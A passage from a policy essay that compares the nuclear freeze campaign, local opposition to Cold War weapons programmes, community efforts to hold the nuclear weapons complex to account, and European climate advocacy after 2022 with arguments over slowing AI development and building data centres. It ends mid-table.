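Wittner argues that the freeze campaign pushed Reagan into arms control. His best evidence comes from the administration. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's military plans. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led officials from several agencies in a campaign against it. In April 1982, a month after the freeze reached Congress, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and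 must never be fought". In May he announced new talks on strategic weapons.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also credits protest with moving Reagan towards talks. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's research, a retired American arms-control negotiator and a former editor of the State Department's historical records accepted his broad argument but disagreed on important points.

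Some of the pressure came from Europe rather than from Forsberg's campaign. In a passage published by History News Network, Reagan recalled that Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted early talks partly because Europeans increasingly favoured unilateral disarmament. Reagan committed to negotiating over missiles in Europe in May 1981, long before the freeze reached Congress. He also feared nuclear war independently of any protest.

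Others give the credit to Reagan's military build-up. ZNetwork's *It was the summer* quotes George Bush saying that the Russians "couldn't keep up", and that if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers", the Cold War would still be going on. This fits Reagan's strategy of straining the Soviet economy until Moscow would accept arms reductions.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the timing. The build-up and the protests were well under way by 1983, but the superpowers signed no major agreement until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Gorbachev agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same. Economic problems may have forced any Soviet leader to economise, but his predecessors had faced many of the same problems without doing so.

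Wittner replies that the peace movement influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev met its leaders often and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He was speaking to an American newspaper, so he had reason to flatter Western readers, but he had also done several things the movement asked for. Public pressure probably helped make Reagan ready to talk, but the talks' success owed more to Gorbachev.

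The campaign was fading by then. The sociologist David Meyer, in *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), attributes this partly to the way American political institutions absorb protest. The freeze's history in Congress fits his account. Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and some experts endorsed it mainly to push Reagan into talks. Moderate senators proposed a "build-down", which would have retired two old warheads for each new one. Reagan added a version of it to his negotiating position, so politicians could now support arms control without supporting a freeze.

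Reagan also adopted some of the freeze campaign's language. The Foreign Policy Association says that by embracing nuclear disarmament he "took the wind out of the sails of the peace movement". He won re-election easily in 1984, and news coverage of the freeze declined. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with another group to form Peace Action.

Wittner overstates the campaign's success when he says it had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. By then both countries had cut their arsenals and stopped testing, but they did so as the Cold War was ending, and no treaty required them to stop production. The Arms Control Association (2025) published a new call for a "mutual and verifiable halt" to the building of nuclear weapons, which would probably be unnecessary if the freeze campaign had succeeded.

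### How far the comparison with AI goes

The freeze shows that advocates can largely answer the charge of unilateral disarmament by asking both countries to stop. A proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together has the same advantage. It would probably also face the same two objections, about who is ahead and who will cheat, and the objection about cheating is harder to answer for AI.

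Missiles and missile factories are large, and American intelligence already knew where the main Soviet ones were. Inspectors can count AI chips and find big data centres, but from outside they can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The freeze had a similar problem with aircraft that could carry nuclear or conventional bombs, and its supporters suggested leaving those aircraft out and controlling the nuclear warheads instead. Most AI hardware also has both civilian and military uses, but it has no separate part like a warhead to control. Cheating could also matter more with AI, because one secret training run might produce the best model in the world, whereas a hundred extra warheads would have changed little.

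The superpowers' governments also owned all the weapons they were negotiating over. The leading American AI models, however, are built by private companies, so Washington would need a domestic law, or at least the companies' cooperation, to keep a promise to Beijing. That gives opponents another chance to block an agreement.

Forsberg's campaign could also build on existing diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating limits on strategic weapons since 1969 and had a standing commission for compliance disputes. The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in May 2024 and agreed to their current dialogue only in September 2026. Neither government has put a joint slowdown on its agenda. Advocates of an AI slowdown would have to help start the kind of negotiations that Forsberg could try to influence.

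The balance of power is different too. Forsberg proposed her freeze when she thought the United States and the Soviet Union were about equal, but most estimates put the United States several months ahead of China in AI. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, so China would have more reason to object. The Soviet Union was similarly behind in 1964, when it rejected a US proposal to freeze the number and characteristics of strategic missiles and bombers because the freeze would have kept it in second place.

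## How have opponents stopped weapons programmes that had national-security backing?

Opponents of American weapons programmes had more success when a weapon threatened the homes or land of people who otherwise supported the armed forces, and when scientists or officials with inside knowledge called it a poor use of defence money. They seldom won by convincing people that the enemy was harmless. Even when they succeeded, the programme usually continued with fewer weapons or at different sites. AI data centres are also unpopular because of their local effects, but companies are still building them very quickly.

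### How a weapon keeps its supporters

Defence contractors can protect a programme in Congress by spreading the work across the country. Lockheed Martin said its F-22 fighter supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states, so a senator from one of those states who thought the plane unnecessary had to justify voting against constituents' jobs. Contractors also hire former officers, who know the weapons and the people who buy them. In 1969 Senator William Proxmire counted more than 2,000 retired senior officers at the 100 largest military contractors. An officer who hoped for such a job had a reason not to question the company's products.

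In the 1950s the armed services also had the advantage of producing most of the estimates of Soviet strength that justified their own budgets. This contributed to two famous cases of threat inflation, the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap".

### The gaps that weren't there

At an air show in July 1955, the Soviet Union flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). American analysts had little information about Soviet factories and assumed that Moscow wanted a large fleet of long-range bombers, as Washington did. In 1957 they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. A year later they cut that estimate to 100 to 200, as the president's son and aide noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

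Photographs from U-2 spy planes had helped correct the estimate. They also let the White House refuse Air Force requests for more bombers. But the White House had to keep the source secret, so the public argument continued.

A second scare began in 1957, when the Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the intelligence agencies' forecasts with what the Soviets built. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study released by the CIA, gives the armed services' separate forecasts.

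| Soviet weapon and date of estimate | Estimated number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, December 1957 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, Air Force in 1960 | About 200 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961, Army and Navy in 1960 | About 50 | 4 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, February 1960 | 250 | 709 at their peak |

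Bird and Bird write that the worst exaggerations came from the service "likely to benefit by an overblown enemy threat", meaning the Air Force. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their lower estimates may have been self-interested too. The CIA had no missiles to buy and still guessed far too high. Analysts thought that underestimating the Soviets could lead to defeat, while overestimating them would only waste some money, so they could inflate the threat without lying. The last row shows that they did not always overestimate. They paid less attention to missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, and underestimated them badly.

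John F. Kennedy used the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, in his 1960 presidential campaign. Anyone who doubted the gap had to prove that the Soviets weren't hiding missiles somewhere in the world's largest country, and satellites made that possible. In September 1961 an intelligence estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the estimated number of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. By then the United States was ahead, and probably had been since 1959.

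People who doubt claims about secret Chinese AI models have a similar problem, and satellites are less help to them. The missile gap shows that experts with secret information can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, though it doesn't prove that China is weaker than it looks.

### Bombs in the backyard

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant mainly to protect the United States from Chinese missiles. China had no missiles that could reach the United States at the time, and didn't test one at full range until 1980. Time's *The ABM* repeated a joke that Sentinel was a defence against "American Republicans, not Chinese Communists". The joke referred to Johnson's wish to avoid accusations of weakness before an election.

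The Army then made a serious political mistake by placing eight of its first ten survey areas for bases near major cities. Sentinel's main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles, so it could have protected those cities from much farther away. Some officials wanted to keep the option of a larger system against the Soviet Union. *Stopping Sentinel*, a 1974 account by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes how residents and scientists used the choice of sites to build opposition to the whole programme.

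In Chicago, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory spent two weeks studying the system, then told the press that the Army planned to put nuclear missiles in the suburbs. At one briefing, an audience member asked how far from the city the missiles could be without becoming less effective. A colonel refused to answer "for security reasons". The physicists pointed out to reporters that anyone could calculate the distance from the missile's published range.

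The general in charge of Sentinel told residents of Libertyville, Illinois, that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The physicists replied by quoting the government's own nuclear weapons handbook, which said one was always possible. They admitted the risk was small but thought it might be as large as the risk of a missile attack on Chicago.

The Army moved the planned Seattle base to an island suburb and the Chicago base to Libertyville, and faced new protests in both places. More than 2,000 people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts. Politicians who had supported Sentinel began to waver, including Senator Henry Jackson of Washington state, one of its strongest defenders. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon moved the sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard.

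Many of the scientists took little satisfaction in this victory, because they cared much more about the arms race than about accidents and feared that Congress would more easily accept missiles in remote places. *Stopping Sentinel* says that Safeguard's main purpose became protecting American missiles from a Soviet attack, but the National Security Archive considers its missions essentially the same as Sentinel's, and Nixon still wanted 12 sites.

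But the protests had made missile defence a national issue, and Congress was now listening to scientists, who testified that an attacker could get past the system cheaply and that its radars were vulnerable. The Senate split evenly in 1969, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote to let Safeguard proceed. By 1970, three years after the government had called the Chinese threat urgent, China still hadn't tested a missile that could reach the United States. That year the hawkish Senate Armed Services Committee approved two more sites to protect American missiles but rejected four intended mainly for defence against China.

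In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each country to two missile-defence sites and 200 interceptors. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird testified that he had accepted the limits because he no longer believed Congress would pay for the full Safeguard system. Another Pentagon official called the system itself a "catalyst" for the agreement. Both may have been right, since Safeguard gave the Soviets a reason to bargain and domestic opposition made the Americans more willing to give it up.

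### MX, the B-1 and the F-22

The Air Force met similar opposition in the West to its MX missile. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the desert valleys of Utah and Nevada. Crews would secretly move each missile among 23 shelters, so the Soviets would have to destroy all 23 to be sure of hitting it. Ranchers feared losing land and scarce water, and the shelters would have made the region a target for thousands of Soviet warheads.

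In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church came out against the plan to base MX missiles in shelters across Utah and Nevada. So did Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, one of Ronald Reagan's closest friends. It was hard to accuse either of weakness towards Moscow. Reagan abandoned the shelters that October. His defence secretary also disliked them, so the opponents may not deserve all the credit.

The protesters kept the shelters out of their valleys but did not stop the MX missile. However, the Air Force had planned the shelters so that MX could survive a Soviet attack, and without them the missile was much worse value for money. Reagan wanted to put 100 in existing silos in Wyoming, which the Soviets could already target, but in 1985 Congress limited the deployment to 50.

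Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 because he thought older B-52s carrying cruise missiles could do the job for less. He didn't dispute that the Soviet Union was dangerous. But the Air Force kept testing its prototypes, the manufacturer still had supporters in Congress, and relations with Moscow got worse. Reagan revived the plane in 1981 and ordered 100. The next president can reverse a cancellation, especially if the people who can build the weapon are still there.

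The F-22 had a more determined opponent inside the government. In 2009 Robert Gates, a Republican whom Barack Obama had kept on as defence secretary, wanted to stop production at 187 planes. He argued that the F-22 was of little use in Iraq and Afghanistan and that the newer F-35 would meet many future needs. Obama threatened a veto, and the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove money for seven more planes. Lockheed Martin made both aircraft, which limited the harm to its workers and probably made the vote easier.

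Gates was too optimistic about China. He said it was projected to have no comparable fighter by 2020, but its J-20 entered service in 2017. Congress may still have been right not to buy more F-22s, since the United States had built many F-35s by then. But opponents of a weapon can understate a threat, and Gates's forecast was more persuasive than a protester's would have been because he was defence secretary.

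### Data centres as neighbours

Zhang's *Democracy vs. data centers* reports that technology executives warn China will win the AI race if local opposition and regulation slow the building of data centres. The race argument is stronger here than in the complaint about safety reports, because developers need data centres to train and run their models, but it has still failed to persuade many towns.

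In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, unanimously rejected a small data centre less than two weeks after the project became public. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion between January and March that year, according to the tracking group Data Center Watch. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March.

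Local governments passed more than 300 bans and moratoriums on data centres between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026 and many in the Midwest and South, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). Many of these places vote Republican, so the movement isn't confined to Trump's opponents. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, voters' support for them fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*.

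Bills in state legislatures were struggling in June while towns and councils were winning, according to *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026). In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican in a state that had welcomed the industry, paused approvals for new connections to the electricity grid and ordered an audit. He could do this without disputing that America must beat China, because a strained grid is a problem for Texans whoever leads in AI.

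### Testing China against the electricity bill

One survey suggests why arguments about local harms work so well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that, among 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026, 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. Only 14 percent expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs, and 5 percent expected it to improve relations with China, though someone can expect worse relations and still want to win the race.

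Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, tested the China argument more directly. They told registered voters that more data centres would boost the economy, create jobs and keep the country competitive with China, then set one of two replies against that argument:

- Build more data centres, but protect consumers and the environment and make technology companies pay their share. This reply came out 44 points ahead.
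- Slow or stop construction because data centres raise costs, harm health and enrich billionaires. This reply came out only 4 points ahead.

The result doesn't show how much the mention of China mattered, because the argument also promised jobs. Russell and colleagues work for Navigator, a progressive polling project, and ran the poll in December 2025, before many people had firm views on data centres. Still, the 40-point difference suggests that many voters wanted data centres on better terms, much as many suburbanites could accept missile defence elsewhere.

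Congress has moved towards the more popular reply. In July 2026 a House committee voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require regulators to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. The bill wouldn't limit how much anyone builds.

### Why AI is harder to stop than a bomber

Local opposition has delayed some projects but has not stopped the industry's growth. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that American data centres may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Nearly half of that was already at an advanced stage of construction. New York's order had delayed almost 1 gigawatt, or about 2 percent of the forecast.

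Delays from all causes may be larger. Goldman Sachs estimated that only 50 to 60 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for the next year or two would arrive on time, according to Xinhua's *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion* (2026). Protests are only one cause, since projects also wait for power and equipment. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has reasons to emphasise American difficulties.

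A developer blocked in one town can often move to another. The Army also tried moving its sites, but it needed only a few, and each drew national news coverage. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, and fewer than one in a hundred has a moratorium. Moving from New Jersey to Ohio may delay the developer, but it doesn't help China. The race argument would be stronger if companies ran out of places to build and went abroad.

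Zhang doubts that fast construction has given China a decisive edge. She blames local subsidies for the country's partly idle data centres, and thinks local opposition can force American developers to explain who will use a data centre before they build it. Her warning about waste is fair, but idle data centres in China don't prove that delays are harmless in the United States, where AI companies complain of too little computing power.

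Opponents of Safeguard and the F-22 could also ask Congress to stop funding them. Most of the money for AI is private, so Congress has no equivalent vote. Governments can withdraw tax breaks, but these are small compared with the investment. Arizona legislators moved to suspend a sales-tax exemption for data centres for three years, which would save the state about $57 million. By comparison, a single project in New Mexico, Project Jupiter, will cost $165 billion.

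Permits and grid connections give governments more leverage, because a company can't easily replace them with its own money. Delay can also frighten investors. Davis and Olson report that Oracle took steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, which had run into local opposition and trouble with permits and electricity. But once a data centre has its permits and electricity, it may never need another vote, whereas a weapon needs money from Congress every year.

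People who want safer AI may also find, as the Argonne physicists did, that their allies want something different. If companies pay for their own power lines and build data centres farther from houses, many neighbours will have what they asked for, but the AI models will be no safer. The Sentinel protests grew beyond a dispute over sites because scientists had a case against the whole system ready once Congress was listening. Safety advocates will need their own case for testing or limits on training.

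Advocates of AI regulation already have insiders who can help, including the employees who signed the July letter. But the Argonne physicists had no competing missile to sell, so they were harder to dismiss as self-interested than Dario Amodei or Sam Altman. No one in the Trump administration has done as Gates did and told Congress that faster AI development is poor value for national security.

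## How did communities hold the secret nuclear weapons complex to account?

People living near America's nuclear weapons plants and its Nevada test site won disclosure, clean-up and compensation, but many waited decades. They measured radioactive fallout themselves, sued under ordinary environmental laws and obtained government records. They seldom asked a court to decide whether the country needed nuclear weapons, so officials could not answer them just by citing the Soviet threat.

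### Secrecy and immunity

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the weapons complex after the Second World War, and the Department of Energy later took over. Hanford in Washington state made plutonium, and Oak Ridge in Tennessee made weapon parts. Fernald, near Cincinnati, made uranium metal, and Rocky Flats, outside Denver, made pits, the plutonium cores of warheads.

For decades the agency regulated itself. Officials considered this necessary because the work was urgent and unusual, according to Resources for the Future's *Cleaning Up the Nuclear Weapons Complex*. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study for Congress, found that the department had also historically avoided telling the public about releases from its plants and their possible health effects. Some secrecy had a military purpose, since a plant's emissions can reveal how much plutonium it makes.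 But people living nearby couldn't tell whether information was being withheld for national security or to spare the agency embarrassment.

Private companies operated the plants at little financial risk because the government reimbursed most of their costs and covered the damages they owed for nuclear incidents, no matter who had caused them. By 1993, people had filed more than $5 billion in environmental lawsuits and claims under existing contracts, according to GAO's *DOE Management* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors. Companies might have refused such dangerous work without this protection, but it also gave them less reason to be careful.

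The government had its own protection against lawsuits. Between 1951 and 1962 the AEC exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued, blaming the fallout for about 500 deaths and injuries. A judge tried 24 representative claims and in 1984 ruled against the government on nine. He found, among other failures, that officials had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

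The government won its appeal on all nine in *Allen v. United States* (1987), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", roughly a decision that involves policy judgment. Congress had told the AEC to protect public health without saying exactly how, so its safety plans were decisions of this kind. The judges thought the government probably could have made better plans, but held that negligence was "irrelevant" to its immunity.

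The plaintiffs might have won if they had shown that an employee ignored a specific order, such as an instruction to take a radiation reading, so vaguer safety duties gave officials more protection. In this case, the plans themselves had ordered too little monitoring.

The court added that the AEC had weighed public safety against "what was felt to be a national necessity", and that judges should not second-guess that decision. Judge McKay agreed reluctantly. He complained that the doctrine "the king can do no wrong" had survived, and said only Congress could help the victims.

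When neighbours sued the companies that had run Hanford, the companies made the opposite defence, arguing that they weren't responsible because the federal government had been in charge of safety, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*. If courts had always accepted both defences, injured people would have had nobody to sue. But in Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983), the same appeals court allowed landowners near Rocky Flats to pursue both the government and its contractors under state law.

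### Children's teeth

Fallout spread beyond the AEC's test site, so citizens could study it even though the agency could classify its records. In December 1958 a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to find out how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. Nuclear explosions produce this radioactive substance, which behaves like calcium in the body. It fell on pastures, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk stored some of it in their bones and teeth.

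Schools, churches and scout groups helped collect the teeth, which Alvarez and Mangano (2022) number at about 320,000. Washington University's dental school tested them in a laboratory that the Public Health Service, a federal agency, had helped pay for.

The results suggested that an average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Washington University's Becker Medical Library reports a hundredfold rise between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965, and says levels rose and fell with the bomb tests. That pattern made it hard to attribute the strontium-90 to anything else. The tooth measurements showed exposure, though, and couldn't show how many children would become ill.

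Eric Reiss, a physician at the university, presented the findings to the Senate in support of the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Alvarez and Mangano say the survey played an important part in the treaty's ratification. Its organisers needed no classified documents, and parents who knew nothing about nuclear strategy could understand the findings.

### A judge asks for proof at Oak Ridge

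In early 1983 a federal employee alleged that Oak Ridge had pollution problems. According to the Radiochemistry Society, the Energy Department admitted that May that its Y-12 plant there had released two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department, and Tennessee joined them.

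They argued that Y-12 needed a permit under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. The department replied that applying this law to a federal weapons plant would conflict with the Atomic Energy Act because it would let states regulate the plant, let other agencies set its safety standards, and force the department to disclose nuclear secrets.

In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984), Judge Robert Taylor of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee rejected all three objections. He noted that the plant already followed other state and federal environmental rules, and that nothing gave the department sole authority over health and safety. He agreed that the waste law could not force the department to reveal restricted nuclear data, but said the department had to show that a permit would require such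 disclosure, and it had only asserted this. If security was at stake, the department could ask the president for an exemption, which it apparently hadn't done.

Taylor put the burden of proof back on the people making the security claim. He left radioactive waste under the Energy Department's control but applied the law to everything else. In an opinion that February, *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, the Justice Department's lawyers similarly concluded that the law generally applied to weapons plants unless a particular requirement clashed with the Atomic Energy Act.

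National security still affected the remedy. Taylor found that Y-12 had broken both the waste law and the Clean Water Act, but he neither closed the plant nor fined the department, partly because Y-12 was a "unique and essential element" of the country's nuclear defences. He ordered the department to apply for the permits it lacked.

Other plants soon faced the same demands. By 1991 the department had gradually been forced to accept that federal and state environmental agencies could regulate hazardous-waste clean-up at its sites, although it still regulated its own nuclear safety. Ohio also tried to fine the department over Fernald, but in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity from such fines. Congress responded that October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous-waste laws.

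### Hanford's records and Fernald's neighbours

In March 1986, after requests from citizens' groups and a long internal debate, the Energy Department agreed to release 19,000 pages about Hanford. Reporters added up the figures and found that the plant had emitted nearly one million curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station emitted 15 to 24 curies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. A later estimate for Hanford was about 740,000 curies.

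The papers also mentioned the Green Run, a secret experiment in which Hanford's operators dissolved reactor fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90. The shorter wait left far more radioactive iodine in the fuel. The department published most of its report on the experiment in 1989, after another request from a local group, but kept important details secret, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear information service.

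Energy Secretary James Watkins acknowledged in July 1990 that radiation from Hanford could have affected people's health. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called this the first official admission of its kind. The largest doses dated from 1944 to 1947, so some of the people exposed had waited more than 40 years for it. Even then they had trouble winning in court. The companies they sued did not contest the size of the releases, but denied that anyone could definitively link the iodine released to a particular person's cancer.

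Fernald's neighbours got a settlement sooner. In 1984 the Energy Department announced that the plant had released about 300 pounds of enriched uranium oxide. Residents also learned that tests three years earlier had found uranium in three private wells. About 100 families formed Fernald Residents for Environmental Safety and Health. In January 1985 residents sued National Lead of Ohio, which ran the plant, over emotional distress and lost property value.

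Residents in the Fernald lawsuit claimed $300 million from the company. In June 1989 the Energy Department offered $78 million to settle the case for 14,000 people, and a judge approved it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). That was about $5,600 per person, though some of the money paid for medical monitoring. The government had to pay because its contract protected the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Drops Appeal of Fernald Lawsuit* reports that the Justice Department then advised that the money could not come from a federal contingency fund, because the residents had sued the company and not the government.

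The lawsuit also gave outsiders evidence. The Washington Post reported that a research institute had used documents from the case to estimate that Fernald released as much as 3.1 million pounds of uranium dust and other radioactive material. The department's highest previous figure was 555,000 pounds. Even so, the University of Cincinnati says that for more than 60 percent of the people monitored, the plant added less than 3.2 percent to the radiation they received from natural and other ordinary sources.

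### The raid on Rocky Flats

Officials at Rocky Flats often refused to answer public questions about hazards, saying the records were classified, according to EBSCO. On June 6, 1989, about 75 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency arrived with a search warrant. They came from another part of the government and could seize the records that residents had been unable to see.

In March 1992 the plant's former operator, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten crimes under hazardous-waste and clean-water laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million, then the largest hazardous-waste fine ever. Some members of the grand jury wanted a larger fine and charges against individual officials. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, the lead prosecutor in Denver had favoured $20 million to $30 million and guilty pleas from some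 individuals, while his colleagues in Washington at first thought $1 million to $6 million might be enough. A House subcommittee blamed timid enforcement. The Justice Department conceded that it had not handled the case "perfectly" but denied that institutional failings were to blame.

The raid affected weapons production more than any of the lawsuits did. The department suspended nuclear work at Rocky Flats in 1989 and never resumed making weapon parts there, according to *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003). But the Cold War was ending, and by the time Rockwell pleaded guilty, no new weapons work was expected at the plant. The government would probably have tried much harder to reopen it if relations with Moscow had still been hostile.

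### Compensation for fallout

Judge McKay had said only Congress could provide compensation, and in 1990 it passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act. The act offered one-time payments to people who developed certain diseases after exposure to bomb tests or uranium mining. People who had lived downwind of the tests could receive $50,000, and people who had taken part in them on site could receive $75,000. Claimants didn't have to prove negligence or that fallout had caused their cancer, the two points on which lawsuits tended to fail.

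The programme expired in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law and raised both payments to $100,000, according to Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025). The new law also covers people who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between 1944 and 1962. The army exploded the first atomic bomb there in July 1945, so some of them had waited 80 years to be covered. The deadline for new claims is the end of 2027. The Office of Rep. Moylan (2026), which is promoting a bill to widen the programme, says that some exposed communities are still excluded.

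### New pits and an old argument

In 2018 the government announced plans to make 80 plutonium pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Four community groups sued, arguing that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that makes warheads, had not properly studied the environmental effects or the alternatives. A federal judge agreed in September 2024, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Assessing Environmental Impact of Pit Production*.

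The two sides then had to agree on a remedy. In a declaration filed by the government and published by Savannah River Site Watch, one of the groups that sued, General Anthony Cotton, who commanded the country's nuclear forces, said that new or modernised warheads "all need new plutonium pits over time". The January 2025 settlement requires the agency to complete a nationwide environmental review within two and a half years. The agency may not install classified equipment in the new Savannah River plant or bring nuclear material into it until it makes a decision based on that review.

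These terms delayed the weapons programme little, if at all, because the agency didn't expect to make pits at Savannah River before the 2030s. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports no similar ban at Los Alamos. But the groups obtained the review while the United States was again modernising its arsenal, so communities don't always have to wait for the security claim to weaken. The Oak Ridge ruling and the first Hanford papers also came before the Cold War ended. The Fernald settlement, Rockwell's fine and the compensation law came in 1989 or later, when it was easier for the government to admit mistakes and close plants.

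### Incident reports at AI companies

Two duties in recent state AI laws, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, have close parallels in Fernald's wells and the Oak Ridge employee's complaint. In both the AI industry and the weapons complex, the people running a dangerous project learn of an accident first and have reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders have fewer ways to check an AI company, because an unreleased model leaves no physical trace like the strontium-90 in children's teeth, so they depend more on employees and required reports.

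AI companies are easier to sue than the AEC was, because they don't have sovereign immunity and generally can't withhold records by calling them classified. They do have trade secrets, though. Judge Taylor said he could not assume that the waste law would expose nuclear data, just as he could not assume it would expose a private company's trade secrets. If a developer objects to an incident report, a legislator could ask which secret the report would reveal and whether the developer could leave it out.

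Compensation is a less useful model for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Payments to the downwinders came decades after the fallout, and no payment could make up for an accident that killed millions of people.

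## What did Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine do to climate advocacy?

Supporters of the nuclear freeze answered a national-security argument, and people living near weapons plants mostly avoided one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European climate advocates made their own, saying that wind farms, solar panels and insulation would free Europe from Russian gas. Oil and gas companies used the war to argue for more drilling and exports. Governments gave each side part of what it wanted.

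### Replacing Russian gas

In 2021 the EU imported 155 billion cubic metres of gas from Russia, about 45 percent of its gas imports and almost 40 percent of all the gas it used, according to the *10-Point Plan to Reduce the European Union’s Reliance on Russian Natural Gas*. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which Western governments founded after the 1973 oil embargo, published the plan a week after the invasion. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said Russia was using gas as an "economic and political weapon" (The National, 2022).

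The IEA's 10-point plan would have cut the EU's imports of Russian gas by more than a third within a year, by finding other suppliers and helping people switch to cleaner alternatives. The IEA called it fully consistent with the EU's climate policies. The EU could have cut imports faster by also switching power stations from gas to coal or oil. According to Agence Europe's *IEA presents 10-point plan to reduce EU dependence on Russian gas*, this could have saved another 28 billion cubic metres before the EU's overall emissions rose. Together with the plan, it would have replaced more than half of Russian imports. The IEA left the option out because of the extra emissions.

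Governments were less selective. Germany had no terminals for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. The German government hired floating terminals, had the first one running before the end of 2022, and let coal plants return from reserve. In Britain, Liz Truss's government lifted the ban on fracking in England, and Rishi Sunak's government restored it about a month later.

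In 2022 the EU also added some gas plants to its green taxonomy, a list of investments it counts as sustainable. The European Commission had settled on the change before the invasion, so the war didn't cause it. After the invasion, opponents argued that more gas plants would help Russia.

The EU's main response was REPowerEU, which RUSI's *Back to Square One* describes as a mixture of new suppliers and clean energy. The EU also told national authorities to presume that wind and solar projects served an overriding public interest, which helped developers get permits faster. Between 2021 and 2024, Europe's renewable capacity grew by 190 gigawatts, or 37 percent. The Deep Dive's *Iran War Sharpens Europe’s Renewable Energy Urgency* reports that this reduced gas imports by as much as Italy uses in a year.

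### What lasted

The 2025 electricity figures below come from Ember's *European Electricity Review 2026* (2026), the figure for the fall in gas demand comes from the European Commission's *AccelerateEU* (2026), and the export shares come from JPT's *A Decade After First Sabine Pass Cargo*.

| | Around the start of the crisis | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power in the EU | Rose in 2022 | Record low, 9.2% of electricity |
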